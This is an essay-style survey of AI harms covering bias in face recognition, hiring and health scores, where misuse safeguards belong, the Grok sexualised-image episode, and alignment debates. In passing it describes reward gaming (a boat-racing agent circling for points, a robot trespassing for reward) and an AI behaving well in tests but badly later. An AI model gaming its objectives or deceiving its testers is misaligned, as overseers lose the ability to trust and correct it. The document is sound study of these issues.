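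Later research has mostly looked for the same fault elsewhere. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) found that when a model predicts a flawed stand-in, giving it more information can make it worse at finding the people who need help. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) describes a method that used a sample of 1,024 patients, 3 percent of the available data, to identify the better thing to predict, so a hospital could check for this fault before buying a score. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) adds that hospitals need staff who would think to check, since data scientists, compliance teams and doctors may all have missed the problem.

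### Face recognition since the first audits

In 2017 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested how well software from three companies could tell men's faces from women's. They used photographs of members of parliament with a balanced range of skin tones, and each company's software made the most errors on darker-skinned women. They sent the companies the results in December and published them two months later, naming the companies. In August 2018 Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test and added two more companies.

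| Company | Gap between best- and worst-served groups, May 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Face++ | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| Microsoft | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5 points |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4 points |

The companies in the first audit released improved software within about seven months. This doesn't prove that the audit caused the improvement, especially as nobody had measured Amazon and Kairos before. But it shows that a large part of the gap could be corrected quickly. When IBM tried to go further by making its data more diverse, it collected people's photographs from the website Flickr without asking them, which supports Powles and Nissenbaum's warning.

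The gaps have lasted longer in recognising a particular person than in telling men from women. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found in 2019 that false positive rates often differed between groups by factors of 10 to more than 100. Accuracy has since improved a great deal. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (2026), the share of correct matches that the best systems missed fell by about two thirds from 2020 to 2025. But among the ten best systems in March 2025, the false positive rate was still about 23 times as high for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans. Singal's *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* reported in September 2026 that the differences remained.

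Progress varies by company. The Federation examined eight developers that had submitted at least four versions of their software to NIST. Toshiba, Idemia and Rank One Computing had reduced the relative gaps by race, sex and age, while SenseTime's had grown and the rest had mixed results. Poor training data is one likely cause of the gaps, and NIST's *FRTE Demographics* notes that false positives differ between groups even when the photographs are good. The ratios are imperfect, since some groups are small and photographs from different countries may differ in more than the faces. The chief scientist of one leading company told the Federation that in practice the company sees a factor of about 1.5 between racial groups. Even so, the differences between companies suggest that some of the remaining gap reflects how hard each has tried to reduce it.

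A false facial recognition match puts someone in jail only if police act on it. By March 2026, the United States had at least nine documented wrongful arrests after false matches, mostly of Black people. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail after software matched him to a grainy picture of a man in a hood and police steered the victim towards identifying him. *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) describes officers who treated a possible match as enough evidence for an arrest when it should have been the start of an investigation.

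Rules for police also have limits. New York's police department tells officers to treat a facial recognition match only as a lead, but it arrested Trevis Williams, who was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect the victim had described. Having a person check each match is a limited safeguard, because people tend to fail on the same difficult images as the software and are worse at recognising faces of races other than their own.

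British police had a partial technical fix for bias in their facial recognition software and gave it up. Forces use the software to compare pictures of suspects with more than 19 million custody photographs. *ICO Demands "Urgent Clarity" on Police Facial Recognition Bias*, by Quinn, reports that in an official test, searches for people who weren't in the database returned a false match 5.5 percent of the time for Black people, 4.0 percent for Asian people and 0.04 percent for white people.

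Police leaders learned of the bias in September 2024 and ordered forces to raise the software's confidence threshold, according to DESIblitz, a British Asian news site. Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that forces got the order reversed after complaining that the higher threshold produced fewer potential suspects. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, heard about the bias more than a year after police leaders did. Its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) calls this "disappointing" and acknowledges that measures to address the bias were under way.

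A higher threshold loses some correct matches, so the police had to choose between more leads and fewer innocent suspects. They chose without telling the regulator, and the harm fell mostly on Black and Asian people. Better software would make the choice easier, but only a rule about who sets the threshold would stop the police from making it in private again.

### Language models and less discriminatory alternatives

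Researchers now test language models for bias by changing only a name or a personal detail. In 2024 Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan at the University of Washington tested models that match résumés to job descriptions. The models favoured names associated with white people in 85 percent of tests and names associated with women in 11 percent. In 2025 Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks found the opposite bias in several chatbot models when the prompts included realistic details about the employer. The models favoured Black and female candidates, with interview rates differing by up to 12 percent. Telling the models not to discriminate didn't reliably help. Suppressing the parts of their internal calculations that represented race and sex reduced the gap to under 1 percent in most cases.

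Medical models have similar faults. Mahmud Omar and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* in 2025 that nine language models gave different advice on the same emergency cases when only the patient's background changed. For example, they recommended CT and MRI scans more often for patients described as having a high income.

Almost anyone would call an unexplained difference of this kind an error. Supporters of affirmative action will dislike the 2024 hiring result and opponents will dislike the 2025 one, but both can ask for a model that ignores the name. A model can pass the test, however, and still reject far more women, for example because it penalizes gaps in employment. Whether that is unfair depends on how well the gaps predict job performance, and American law has a useful procedure for deciding this.

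Suppose a hiring program accepts 60 percent of men and 42 percent of women. The women's rate is 70 percent of the men's, below the 80 percent that US regulators use as a warning sign. Selbst and colleagues point out that this ratio is only the first of three steps:

1. The applicant shows that the hiring test has an unequal effect.
2. The employer shows that the test is related to the job and necessary for the business.
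3. The applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative that discriminates less.

The third step separates many correctable errors from value choices. If another model picks good workers just as well and rejects fewer women, the employer gains nothing from the extra rejections. If every model that rejects fewer women is worse at picking good workers, someone has to decide how much accuracy to give up.

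Software makes such alternatives much easier to find. A company can train hundreds of models on the same data, and many will be about equally accurate but treat groups differently. For example, the hospital models' predictions were highly correlated, yet the Black share of the highest-risk group was nearly twice as large under one model as under another. Emily Black and colleagues argued in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) that companies should therefore have a duty to search for these alternatives, since they have the data and an applicant doesn't. The model that looks fairest among several hundred will look that way partly by chance, so the company should confirm the result on new data.

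In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to cases about unequal effects. Workers can still sue because the order didn't repeal the employment statute, but they have less government help in finding out what an employer's software does. Some states have tightened their rules. California's rules on automated hiring decisions took effect in October 2025, and an Illinois law against discriminatory uses of AI in employment followed in January 2026.

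The EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems, including hiring software, to examine their training data for bias and take steps to correct it. It also lets them process sensitive data such as ethnicity when they strictly need it for that purpose, because they can't measure a gap between ethnic groups without knowing applicants' ethnicity. The Digital Omnibus, which amends the Act, postponed these duties for hiring software from August 2026 to December 2027. Until then, searching for fairer models is mostly voluntary under the Act, though older discrimination law still applies.

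### If the system were accurate, should anyone use it?

*Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms* (Guariglia, 2025) repeats the position of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, that police face recognition is too dangerous "whether it is fully accurate or not". A system that made no mistakes could identify everyone at a protest, and correcting a system's errors for dark-skinned women would make it better at identifying them there.

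Greater accuracy can increase the total number of errors. If a new version makes a tenth as many mistakes per search and police respond by running twenty times as many searches, they will get twice as many wrong matches.

The usual reply compares the software with the people it would replace. *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People* (Mullainathan, 2019) compares the hospital study with an earlier résumé experiment, both of which Mullainathan worked on. In the experiment, fictitious applicants with white-sounding names got 50 percent more callbacks than identical applicants with Black-sounding names. The researchers had to secretly apply for jobs for months to detect this bias, and nobody has found a reliable way to change the hiring managers. In the hospital study, researchers diagnosed the algorithm's bias with a statistical exercise and soon had a prototype that fixed it.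 Mullainathan added that this advantage depends on proper regulation, including stored data and trained auditors, which the United States did not have.

This is a good reply when somebody has to make the decision anyway. A hospital with a limited number of nurses must choose which patients get them, and refusing the corrected score would leave that choice to doctors or to chance. It is a weak reply for mass face recognition, because police could not compare a stranger with 19 million photographs before they had the software, and turning it off would remove that new power.

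There is also historical reason to doubt that work on bias distracts people from asking whether to refuse a technology. Campaigners cited the 2018 audit when they urged Amazon to stop selling face recognition to the police. In June 2020, during protests over racism and policing, IBM left the market and Amazon and Microsoft suspended sales to police. San Francisco and Boston banned police use. The protests probably mattered more than the audit, but measuring the bias gave opponents evidence they would otherwise have lacked.

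Relying on that evidence is risky for them because a ban based on unequal error rates loses its justification if the rates become equal. Restrictions on use are more durable. Montana and Utah require a warrant, Maryland limits searches to serious crimes, and the EU's AI Act bans building face databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet, however accurate the resulting system is.

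## Decide where a safeguard belongs: misuse of AI models

Face recognition can do harm even when it makes no mistakes, and so can a chatbot that writes a perfect email for a fraudster. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) argues more generally that people can rarely judge whether a model is safe without knowing who is using it and for what, so the main defences against misuse belong outside the model. In their view, a model that nobody can misuse is as unlikely as "a computer that can't be used for bad things".

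### What the model can't see

The main example is phishing, in which a criminal emails someone to trick them into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may contain only a deadline and a request to open a file. The malicious part is in the file, which the model isn't given, so a model that refused to write such emails would have to refuse honest ones too. A mail scanner can examine the file itself, and it works equally well on emails that people wrote.

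Biology raises the same difficulty, since most of what a bioterrorist would ask is ordinary synthetic biology. Disinformation does too, since a model that never wrote anything false could still help a propagandist. The essay cites research in which true but misleading content increased vaccine hesitancy about 50 times as much as false content did.

Safety engineers also judge machines by where people use them. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, give the example of a humanoid robot. In a care home it must limit the force it uses on frail people, while in a factory the most important safeguard may be a way for maintenance staff to switch off its autonomy before they start work. A car industry standard lets engineers assess a part without knowing which vehicle it will go into, but they then have to consider every possible use. This is hard even for an electric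 motor, which has far fewer uses than a language model.

The dispute is mostly about where to put technical measures such as mail scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses, although the essay may sound like another version of the "social, not technical" argument.

| Place | Example | What the safeguard can take into account |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Leaving out texts about dangerous pathogens | The subject of each text |
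| The model | Training it to refuse some requests | The conversation |
| The service around the model | Filters, identity checks, monitoring of accounts | The user's history and perhaps identity |
| The point of attack | A mail scanner or a bank's fraud check | The attachment or payment itself |

*Position* (Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) describes safeguards in the data, the model and the surrounding system. Narayanan and Kapoor think most of the effort should go into safeguards at the point of attack.

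The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safeguards make sense in the model and others in the system or its surroundings. Choosing between them takes care, and O'Keefe finds it unhelpful to rule out either kind in general. The two sides are closer than their titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor say that training models to refuse is useful. They also make an exception for AI-made child sexual abuse material, which is harmful whatever anyone does with it. The two sides still disagree about where safeguards should go by default, but that does not help much in deciding where a particular safeguard belongs.

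### When it is worth refusing everyone

Narayanan and Kapoor originally made a similar exception for sexual images of people who haven't consented. A reader pointed out that a model can't detect whether someone has consented, so it can refuse these images only by refusing all intimate images. Narayanan and Kapoor corrected the essay and now call the case an excellent example of their rule. But they also call a blanket refusal to generate nudes "a worthwhile tradeoff", because it hinders honest users much less than a refusal to write emails would.

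A short formula expresses the trade-off. Let *p* be the share of requests that are abusive, *H* the harm from each abusive request, *C* the cost of refusing an honest one, and *d* the displacement. Refusing everyone is worthwhile if

p × H × (1 − d) > (1 − p) × C.

A model's lack of information about a user's intentions doesn't settle whether it should refuse a request. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 in 1,000 requests for a business email comes from a fraudster, and half of the fraudsters would get the email written some other way. Refusing every request is worthwhile only if a fraudulent email does about 2,000 times as much harm as refusing an honest request. Now suppose 900 of 1,000 requests to undress somebody in a photograph are abusive, and half of the abusers would get the image some other way. The model has equally little information about each user's intentions, but refusing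 every request is worthwhile even if an abusive image does only a quarter as much harm as refusing an honest request, and in reality it does far more.

A company can also get the missing context by checking who the user is. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes that only verified users should get answers that could be either useful or dangerous. A virologist at a university could then get help that an anonymous user couldn't. This would reduce both mistaken refusals and answers that should have been refused. However, the proposal is only an outline, and it could shut out capable people who don't work for a recognised institution.

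Monitoring accounts also provides context, and Narayanan and Kapoor consider it much easier than judging one request at a time. An invented example shows why. Suppose 1 percent of an honest user's requests look suspicious, compared with 5 percent of a criminal's. A filter that blocks suspicious requests stops only one in twenty of the criminal's. But over 200 requests, an honest user makes about 2 suspicious ones and a criminal about 10. Flagging every account with at least 8 would catch nearly 80 percent of the criminals and only about 0.1 percent of honest users. People still need to check the flagged accounts before the company acts on them.

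Monitoring is too slow when a single request, such as one for a sexual image, does the damage. Open models, which anyone can download and run, are also hard to monitor because the developer usually doesn't see how people use them.

### Measuring misuse against a baseline

The debate about open models prompted Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, to set out a procedure for estimating marginal risk. For each kind of misuse, an analyst should:

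1. Describe the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. List the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Ask how easily new or improved defences could deal with the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

They checked seven studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. Those six hadn't shown an increase in risk, though this didn't mean they were wrong. For example, a study might show that a model gives accurate information about a pathogen but include no check of whether Wikipedia does too.

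Kapoor and colleagues also worked through two cases themselves. They judged the marginal risk low for software that finds security flaws, because attackers and defenders had both used automated tools for years. AI has become far better at finding flaws since early 2024, so that judgement needs redoing. They found a considerable marginal risk for sexual images of real people. People had long made such images with Photoshop, but once someone has adapted an open model to depict a particular person, almost anybody can use it. Many of these models run on a phone or laptop, so nobody can recall them. The researchers thought it more practical to act against the distribution of the adapted models and of the images themselves.

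Comparing each new model only with the previous one can hide a growing risk. If every release adds 5 percent to the possible harm, each one looks harmless, but after ten releases the harm has grown by 63 percent. An analyst should therefore also compare new models with what was possible on a fixed date. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with any baseline, and a comparison on release day isn't enough because people may later remove a model's safeguards by retraining it.

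Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure doesn't weigh the benefits of openness or cover risks nobody has thought of. But it makes people say which step limits the harm, and someone has now tested that in a biology laboratory.

### What AI added in a biology laboratory

The fear in biology is that AI could help an untrained person make a dangerous virus. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that the information is already available and that the laboratory work is the hard part. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that model how a scientist builds a virus from its genetic sequence (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety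 classifiers switched off.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. This fits the view that lack of information isn't the main obstacle.

So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. With so few successes, the trial would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group also did somewhat better at growing cells (69 percent succeeded, against 55 percent without AI) and got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. An analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI made success at a typical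 task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

So models from mid-2025 probably gave novices modest help. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials and recruited only novices, so the trial didn't test whether AI helps people obtain supplies or how much it helps a trained biologist. Today's models are also much more capable.

Developers had already become more cautious. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards in May 2025 because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people make such weapons. In Anthropic's trial, where participants wrote plans instead of handling cells, the model raised scores about 2.5-fold. Hong's participants had access to the same model, so for novices planning may matter less than practical skill. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026) treats Opus 5.5 as reaching the company's threshold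 for chemical and biological weapons that already exist. In November the company judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold for novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

### Filtering data and screening DNA orders

Narayanan and Kapoor say that to be *sure* a model couldn't help bioterrorists, a developer would have to make it refuse all bioengineering. Few safeguards could provide that certainty, but a partial one may still work well. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models from scratch after filtering text about dangerous biology out of the training data. The filtered models knew much less about the subject and did no worse on unrelated tests. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining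 on the missing material, over ten times as much as earlier safeguards had.

This kind of safety is a property of the model itself, and it works in open models, where refusals and monitoring are weakest. But the models studied were small by current standards, and a filtered model can still use information it hasn't memorised, so O'Brien and colleagues recommend adding other defences.

Checks on DNA orders are the best biological example of a defence at the point of attack. Many companies that make DNA to order compare each request with sequences from dangerous organisms and check that the customer has a legitimate reason for it. They see the order and the customer, which a chatbot usually can't, and the check works whether the customer learned from an AI model or a textbook. The software needs updating as AI gets better at designing proteins. In 2025 Bruce Wittmann and colleagues reported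 in *Science* that they had found weaknesses in how it handles AI-designed proteins and had helped suppliers fix them.

Voluntary screening leaves gaps because screening costs money, and a supplier that skips it can undercut its competitors. Under a 2024 US framework, federally funded researchers were to buy only from suppliers that screen. In May 2025 the president ordered officials to revise or replace it. As with car immobilisers, the law determines how much of the market a technical measure covers.

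Safeguards in different places also fail for different reasons. If model safeguards stop 80 percent of dangerous attempts and DNA screening stops 90 percent, only 2 percent get past both, assuming the failures are independent. Safety engineers call it a common mode failure when several parts of a system fail in the same way at once, and McDermid and colleagues suggest looking for such failures in AI guardrails. A model's refusals and the filter around it may well miss the same request if the developer trained both on similar examples. The DNA supplier's screening software is less likely to miss the same attempts, so it probably adds more protection than a second filter would.

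### Grok and the photographs on X

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes the chatbot Grok, which has a public account on the social network X. In late December 2025 people began asking it to undress women and children in photographs, and it posted the results for everyone to see. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that users didn't need to trick the system, because simple requests worked.

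*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) gives the best estimates of the scale. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, up from 311,762 in the previous nine. At least 1.8 million of them probably contained sexualised images of women, an average of more than 8,000 an hour. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that there were about three million sexualised images when those of men and children were included. It found 101 sexualised images of children in a sample of 20,000, which implies about 23,000 in total. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, the center's estimate doesn't separate altered photographs of real people from images that Grok made from text alone.

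Tools for making sexualised images already existed, so the marginal risk from Grok came mostly from convenience and reach. MrDeepfakes, a large forum for sexual deepfakes, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. Grok was producing about that many sexualised images every five hours, though images are easier to make than videos.

The company first responded by warning users. Musk wrote on 3 January that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. An X spokesperson quoted by TechSpot said the same and added that the company removes illegal content and suspends accounts. X restricted image-making five days after Musk's statement. At its average rate, Grok would have posted about a million more sexualised images of women in those five days.

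Missing context would be a weak defense of the delay. In AI Forensics' sample, 95 percent of the posts that mentioned Grok were replies to someone else's post, so the system could often have detected that the person asking hadn't posted the photograph. That doesn't prove a lack of consent, but it is a good reason to refuse. xAI also didn't object to refusals in principle. Its *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) describes training another Grok model to refuse requests that would make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons easier to develop.

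### What the restrictions changed

From 8 or 9 January, only paying users could make images through Grok's account on X. On 14 January the company announced that it had stopped all users from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothes (Bloomberg Law, *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People*, 2026). According to DW, it also blocked users from generating such images from scratch where they are illegal.

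Around the new year, about half of the images in AI Forensics' sample showed people in minimal clothing, but on 13 and 14 January fewer than 10 percent did. Most of the fall had therefore happened by the time X announced its second set of restrictions, perhaps because the company had already changed the system or because different people were requesting images.

The number of images showing people in minimal clothing probably fell even further than their share. Before the first restriction, verified users, who mostly pay for the service, made 22 percent of the images. If they kept making as many, and the share showing minimal clothing fell from 50 to 10 percent, the number of such images fell by about 96 percent. This rough estimate suggests that the restrictions worked well where they applied.

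X's safeguards protected its public feed but didn't apply to Grok's own app and website, which continued to produce explicit images in private. This was partly a choice about where to put the safeguards.

Some abuse would have moved elsewhere anyway. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) studied spring 2025, when the site MrDeepfakes closed and the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a bill against sexual images of this kind. Posts in a section of the forum 4chan where people request sexual deepfakes rose well above the level expected from similar forums. The evidence is fairly weak, because 4chan had also been offline for part of April and the comparison gave a p-value of 0.10. Still, it suggests that legal pressure and site closures also push abuse elsewhere, so displacement isn't a reason to prefer social measures.

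Displacement was probably lower for Grok. Its output rose fourteenfold within days of Musk sharing a picture of himself in a bikini, which suggests that many users acted on impulse. Someone who asks for an image because it takes one sentence is less likely to look for a specialist forum.

Government pressure probably helped to bring about the technical changes. On 12 January, two days before X announced the wider restrictions, Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok, and Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened an investigation into X. The legal process has been much slower. Digital Policy Alert records that the case was still open in October, when Ofcom narrowed it to X's duties on illegal content and on complaints. Ofcom can fine X up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, but the same source records that it decided in February that xAI, the company that built the model, was outside its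 jurisdiction in the case.

### Who gains when users get the blame

A company that blames its users avoids the cost of changing its product and may avoid paying for the harm. AI Forensics notes that xAI's terms make users responsible for what Grok produces, while xAI claims broad rights over their data. In July 2026 xAI sued a man who had used Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children, according to Moon's *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes* (2026). The same month it asked a federal court to block a Minnesota law against apps that make such images, as National Memo's *Musk Fighting To Protect AI Apps (Such As Grok)* (2026) reports.

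Suing the user is justified if the allegations are true, but it doesn't show that the company did enough. Oregon and Virginia argued in lawsuits in November 2026 that it did far too little. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* that the states claim the company deliberately gave Grok weak safeguards to attract users. No court has yet decided whether this claim is true.

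The slogan "Guns don't kill people, people kill people" uses the same argument. A gun has no intentions, but the choice of weapon affects how many victims die. Franklin Zimring found in 1968 that gun attacks in Chicago were about five times as likely to kill as knife attacks. A measure that made attackers switch from guns to knives could therefore save lives even if the number of attacks stayed the same. Gun makers have benefited greatly from the emphasis on criminals, since a 2005 federal law protects them from most lawsuits over crimes committed with their products.

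The comparison also understates how much control some AI companies have. A gun maker can't see what happens to a gun after selling it, but Grok makes every image on computers that its owner controls, so the owner can refuse each request as it arrives. The developer of an open model is more like the gun maker, because people can run the model on their own computers.

OpenAI's defence in the Raine case is harder to judge. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI, alleging that the chatbot had encouraged him and discouraged him from confiding in his family. According to news reports, OpenAI's November 2025 reply attributed the harm at least partly to his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of the product.

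That wording sounds callous, but the defence has a fair version. A death like this can have many causes, and California's courts can divide responsibility among several parties. OpenAI said ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that its terms barred minors from using it without a parent's consent. Defendants also tend to list every possible defence in their first reply, because they may lose any they leave out. And a company that was liable for every bad outcome might stop its chatbot from talking to distressed people at all, including those it would have helped.

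The weakest part is the word "unforeseeable". OpenAI had built safeguards for conversations about suicide, so it had foreseen them, and in August 2025 it acknowledged that these safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. Under American product law, manufacturers are generally expected to guard against misuse they can foresee. The word "misuse" also puts a boy in distress in the same category as a man who makes sexual images of his neighbours, even though threatening users with consequences might deter the man and does not help the boy.

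### The cheapest place to prevent the harm

Narayanan and Kapoor mention a legal principle that helps with such cases, the least-cost avoider rule, which the legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). The rule places liability on whoever can prevent a harm at the lowest cost, which gives that party a reason to prevent it.

Suppose people use an image service to make 10,000 abusive images a year, and each does $500 of harm. These figures are invented. The developer's cost includes the loss from refusing honest requests.

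| Who acts | What they do | Cost per year | Images prevented | Cost per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Refuses to undress people in photographs | $200,000 | 8,000 | $25 |
| Social network | Detects and removes the images | $300,000 | 5,000 | $60 |
| Victims | Search for images and ask for their removal | $1,000,000 | 1,000 | $1,000 |

The developer is the least-cost avoider, so it should act first, but that doesn't excuse everyone else. After the developer has acted, 2,000 images remain, and the social network could stop half of them at $300 each. That is less than the harm each image does, so the network should act too.

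The law can punish the users it catches and still hold the company liable for leaving out a cheap safeguard. If the threat of punishment reliably stopped people, the abuser would be the least-cost avoider, since not asking for the image takes no effort. But many users are anonymous or live abroad, and courts can't try thousands of cases an hour.

The answer changes if the model is open. People who run the model themselves can change it, so suppose the developer's refusals prevent only 500 images. Each prevented image then costs the developer $400, and the social network becomes the least-cost avoider. The developer can still help before release, for example by leaving sexual images out of the training data, but after release most of the useful safeguards have to come from others.

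Raine's conversations were on OpenAI's service, where the company could still act. His parents couldn't see the conversations. According to their complaint, OpenAI's software had flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm. If that is correct, OpenAI could have acted on the warnings far more easily than anyone else, whatever share of the blame a court assigns to it.

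## Check whether each remedy needs the other: AI alignment

Alignment may look like the most technical problem in AI, because a system that pursues goals nobody intended can do harm even if nobody misuses it. Critics have still made at least four social arguments about it, though most of these critics want technical research to continue. The filter and the banking reform in the fraud example each did some good alone, but technical and social remedies for alignment may each achieve little until the other is in place.

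### Whose values count?

Some engineers hope to work out how to make an AI system follow values reliably, and then load the values later. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) calls this the "simple thesis" and gives two reasons to doubt it.

First, training methods may favour some values over others. In reinforcement learning, a system tries many actions and learns the ones that earn the most points. That suits utilitarianism, in which the right act is the one that produces the most happiness overall, better than it suits rights, which forbid some acts whatever they would achieve. Suppose a delivery robot earns 10 points for a parcel and loses 5 for crossing a private garden. If the garden is the only way through, the robot will cross it for a net gain of 5 points. A larger penalty makes trespassing rarer, but the robot will still trespass whenever the reward outweighs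 the penalty.

The second reason is that even if a system learns values by watching people, somebody still has to choose which people it watches, and those people may be wrong. Gabriel concludes that there are "limits to what can be done by technologists alone".

This is a good argument against leaving the choice of values to engineers, but their work is just as necessary, because people who agree on fair principles still need a system that follows them. Some failures also don't involve a contested value. Gabriel mentions an AI agent in a boat-racing game that learned to circle endlessly for points instead of finishing the race. It failed by almost anyone's standards, as did the hospital score that predicted cost.

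### Competition and corporate power

David Krueger, a machine learning researcher, argues in the talk *Sociotechnical AI safety* that companies have too little reason to make AI safe, because most of the benefit of safety goes to others. Krueger imagines a developer who can earn a billion dollars from a system with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. If we value a life at $10 million, somewhat less than US regulators do, the developer's expected loss from dying is $10, while the expected loss to the world's 8 billion people is $80 billion.

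Better alignment can make this worse for a while. A badly aligned system isn't worth deploying, but as its alignment improves, it becomes useful before it becomes trustworthy. Krueger calls the stage in between the "ditch of danger". Competition also discourages human oversight, because a company that discusses its results for weeks before acting will fall behind one that lets the AI act in milliseconds.

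Krueger also says that if alignment succeeded, systems that obey their developers would give a few companies enormous power, while systems that obey every user might produce something like anarchy.

In a 2017 essay for BuzzFeed News, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang compared technology companies that pursue growth whatever the consequences to an imagined AI that destroys civilisation to grow more strawberries. In *The New Yorker* in 2023, Chiang argued that the real danger is companies using AI to enrich shareholders at the expense of workers and the environment. An AI that helped a company do this would be aligned by the usual definition, so progress in alignment can't resolve Chiang's objection and could strengthen it.

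But the objection doesn't show that worries about the systems' own goals are mistaken. If a government took over an AI company, it would inherit the same models and the same uncertainty about what they will do.

### Harm from systems that do as they are told

Companies and governments also depend on people who can refuse an order, strike or talk to a reporter. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, consider what happens if that dependence ends. (Krueger is one of the co-authors.) In outline, they argue that:

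1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work.
2. As AI gets better at that work, organisations that keep people in charge lose to competitors that don't.
3. The systems then have less reason to serve people. A state that lives on taxes from AI companies can ignore its citizens more easily, as some oil states do.
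4. Losses in one area cause losses in others. A company that grows rich by replacing its staff can spend more on lobbying.
5. Eventually people can't influence what happens to them, and may not even be able to secure food and land.

This can happen without any AI system disobeying anyone, so Kulveit and colleagues say that aligning individual systems is not sufficient. They also say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing the outcome.

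Some obvious remedies could backfire. For example, if the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, citizens come to depend on those payments while losing the leverage they had from funding the state. Suppose taxes on workers supply 80 percent of revenue today and 10 percent in thirty years. A general strike that now threatens most of the budget would then threaten a tenth of it.

The third step seems the least certain. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that good institutions can survive when citizens lose leverage over the state. But Norway still needed Norwegian workers and soldiers. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) identifies a different weakness, which is that gradual scenarios assume technological progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. Millions of people without incomes might well interrupt it, for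 example by electing a government that stops data centre construction.

Kulveit and colleagues propose remedies that are partly technical. They want ways to measure how many major corporate decisions AI makes, and AI delegates that can argue for a person's interests. A delegate that secretly served someone else would be worse than none, so this social remedy works only if the delegate is aligned.

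### The case for resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor argued that safety is not a property of a model, and they extend the point to alignment in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They think companies will give AI important decisions only after it has handled less important ones well. If a robot sent to get paperclips steals them because that is quicker, they expect its owner to switch it off long before anyone lets it run a factory. They accept that an AI could behave well in tests and badly later, but call such deception "a mere engineering problem", partly because testers can examine its internal workings.

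They also call catastrophic misalignment speculative, in the sense that nobody knows whether the true risk is zero. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers gave a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth, until better measurements settled the question.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, the capacity to limit harm and adapt when something goes wrong. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they contrast it with "the false comfort of prediction" and with trying to prevent all harm. Stronger defences for power grids and computer networks would help against both a misaligned AI and a human attacker. They also want many organisations to have AI, because they consider concentrated power a bigger problem than accidents.

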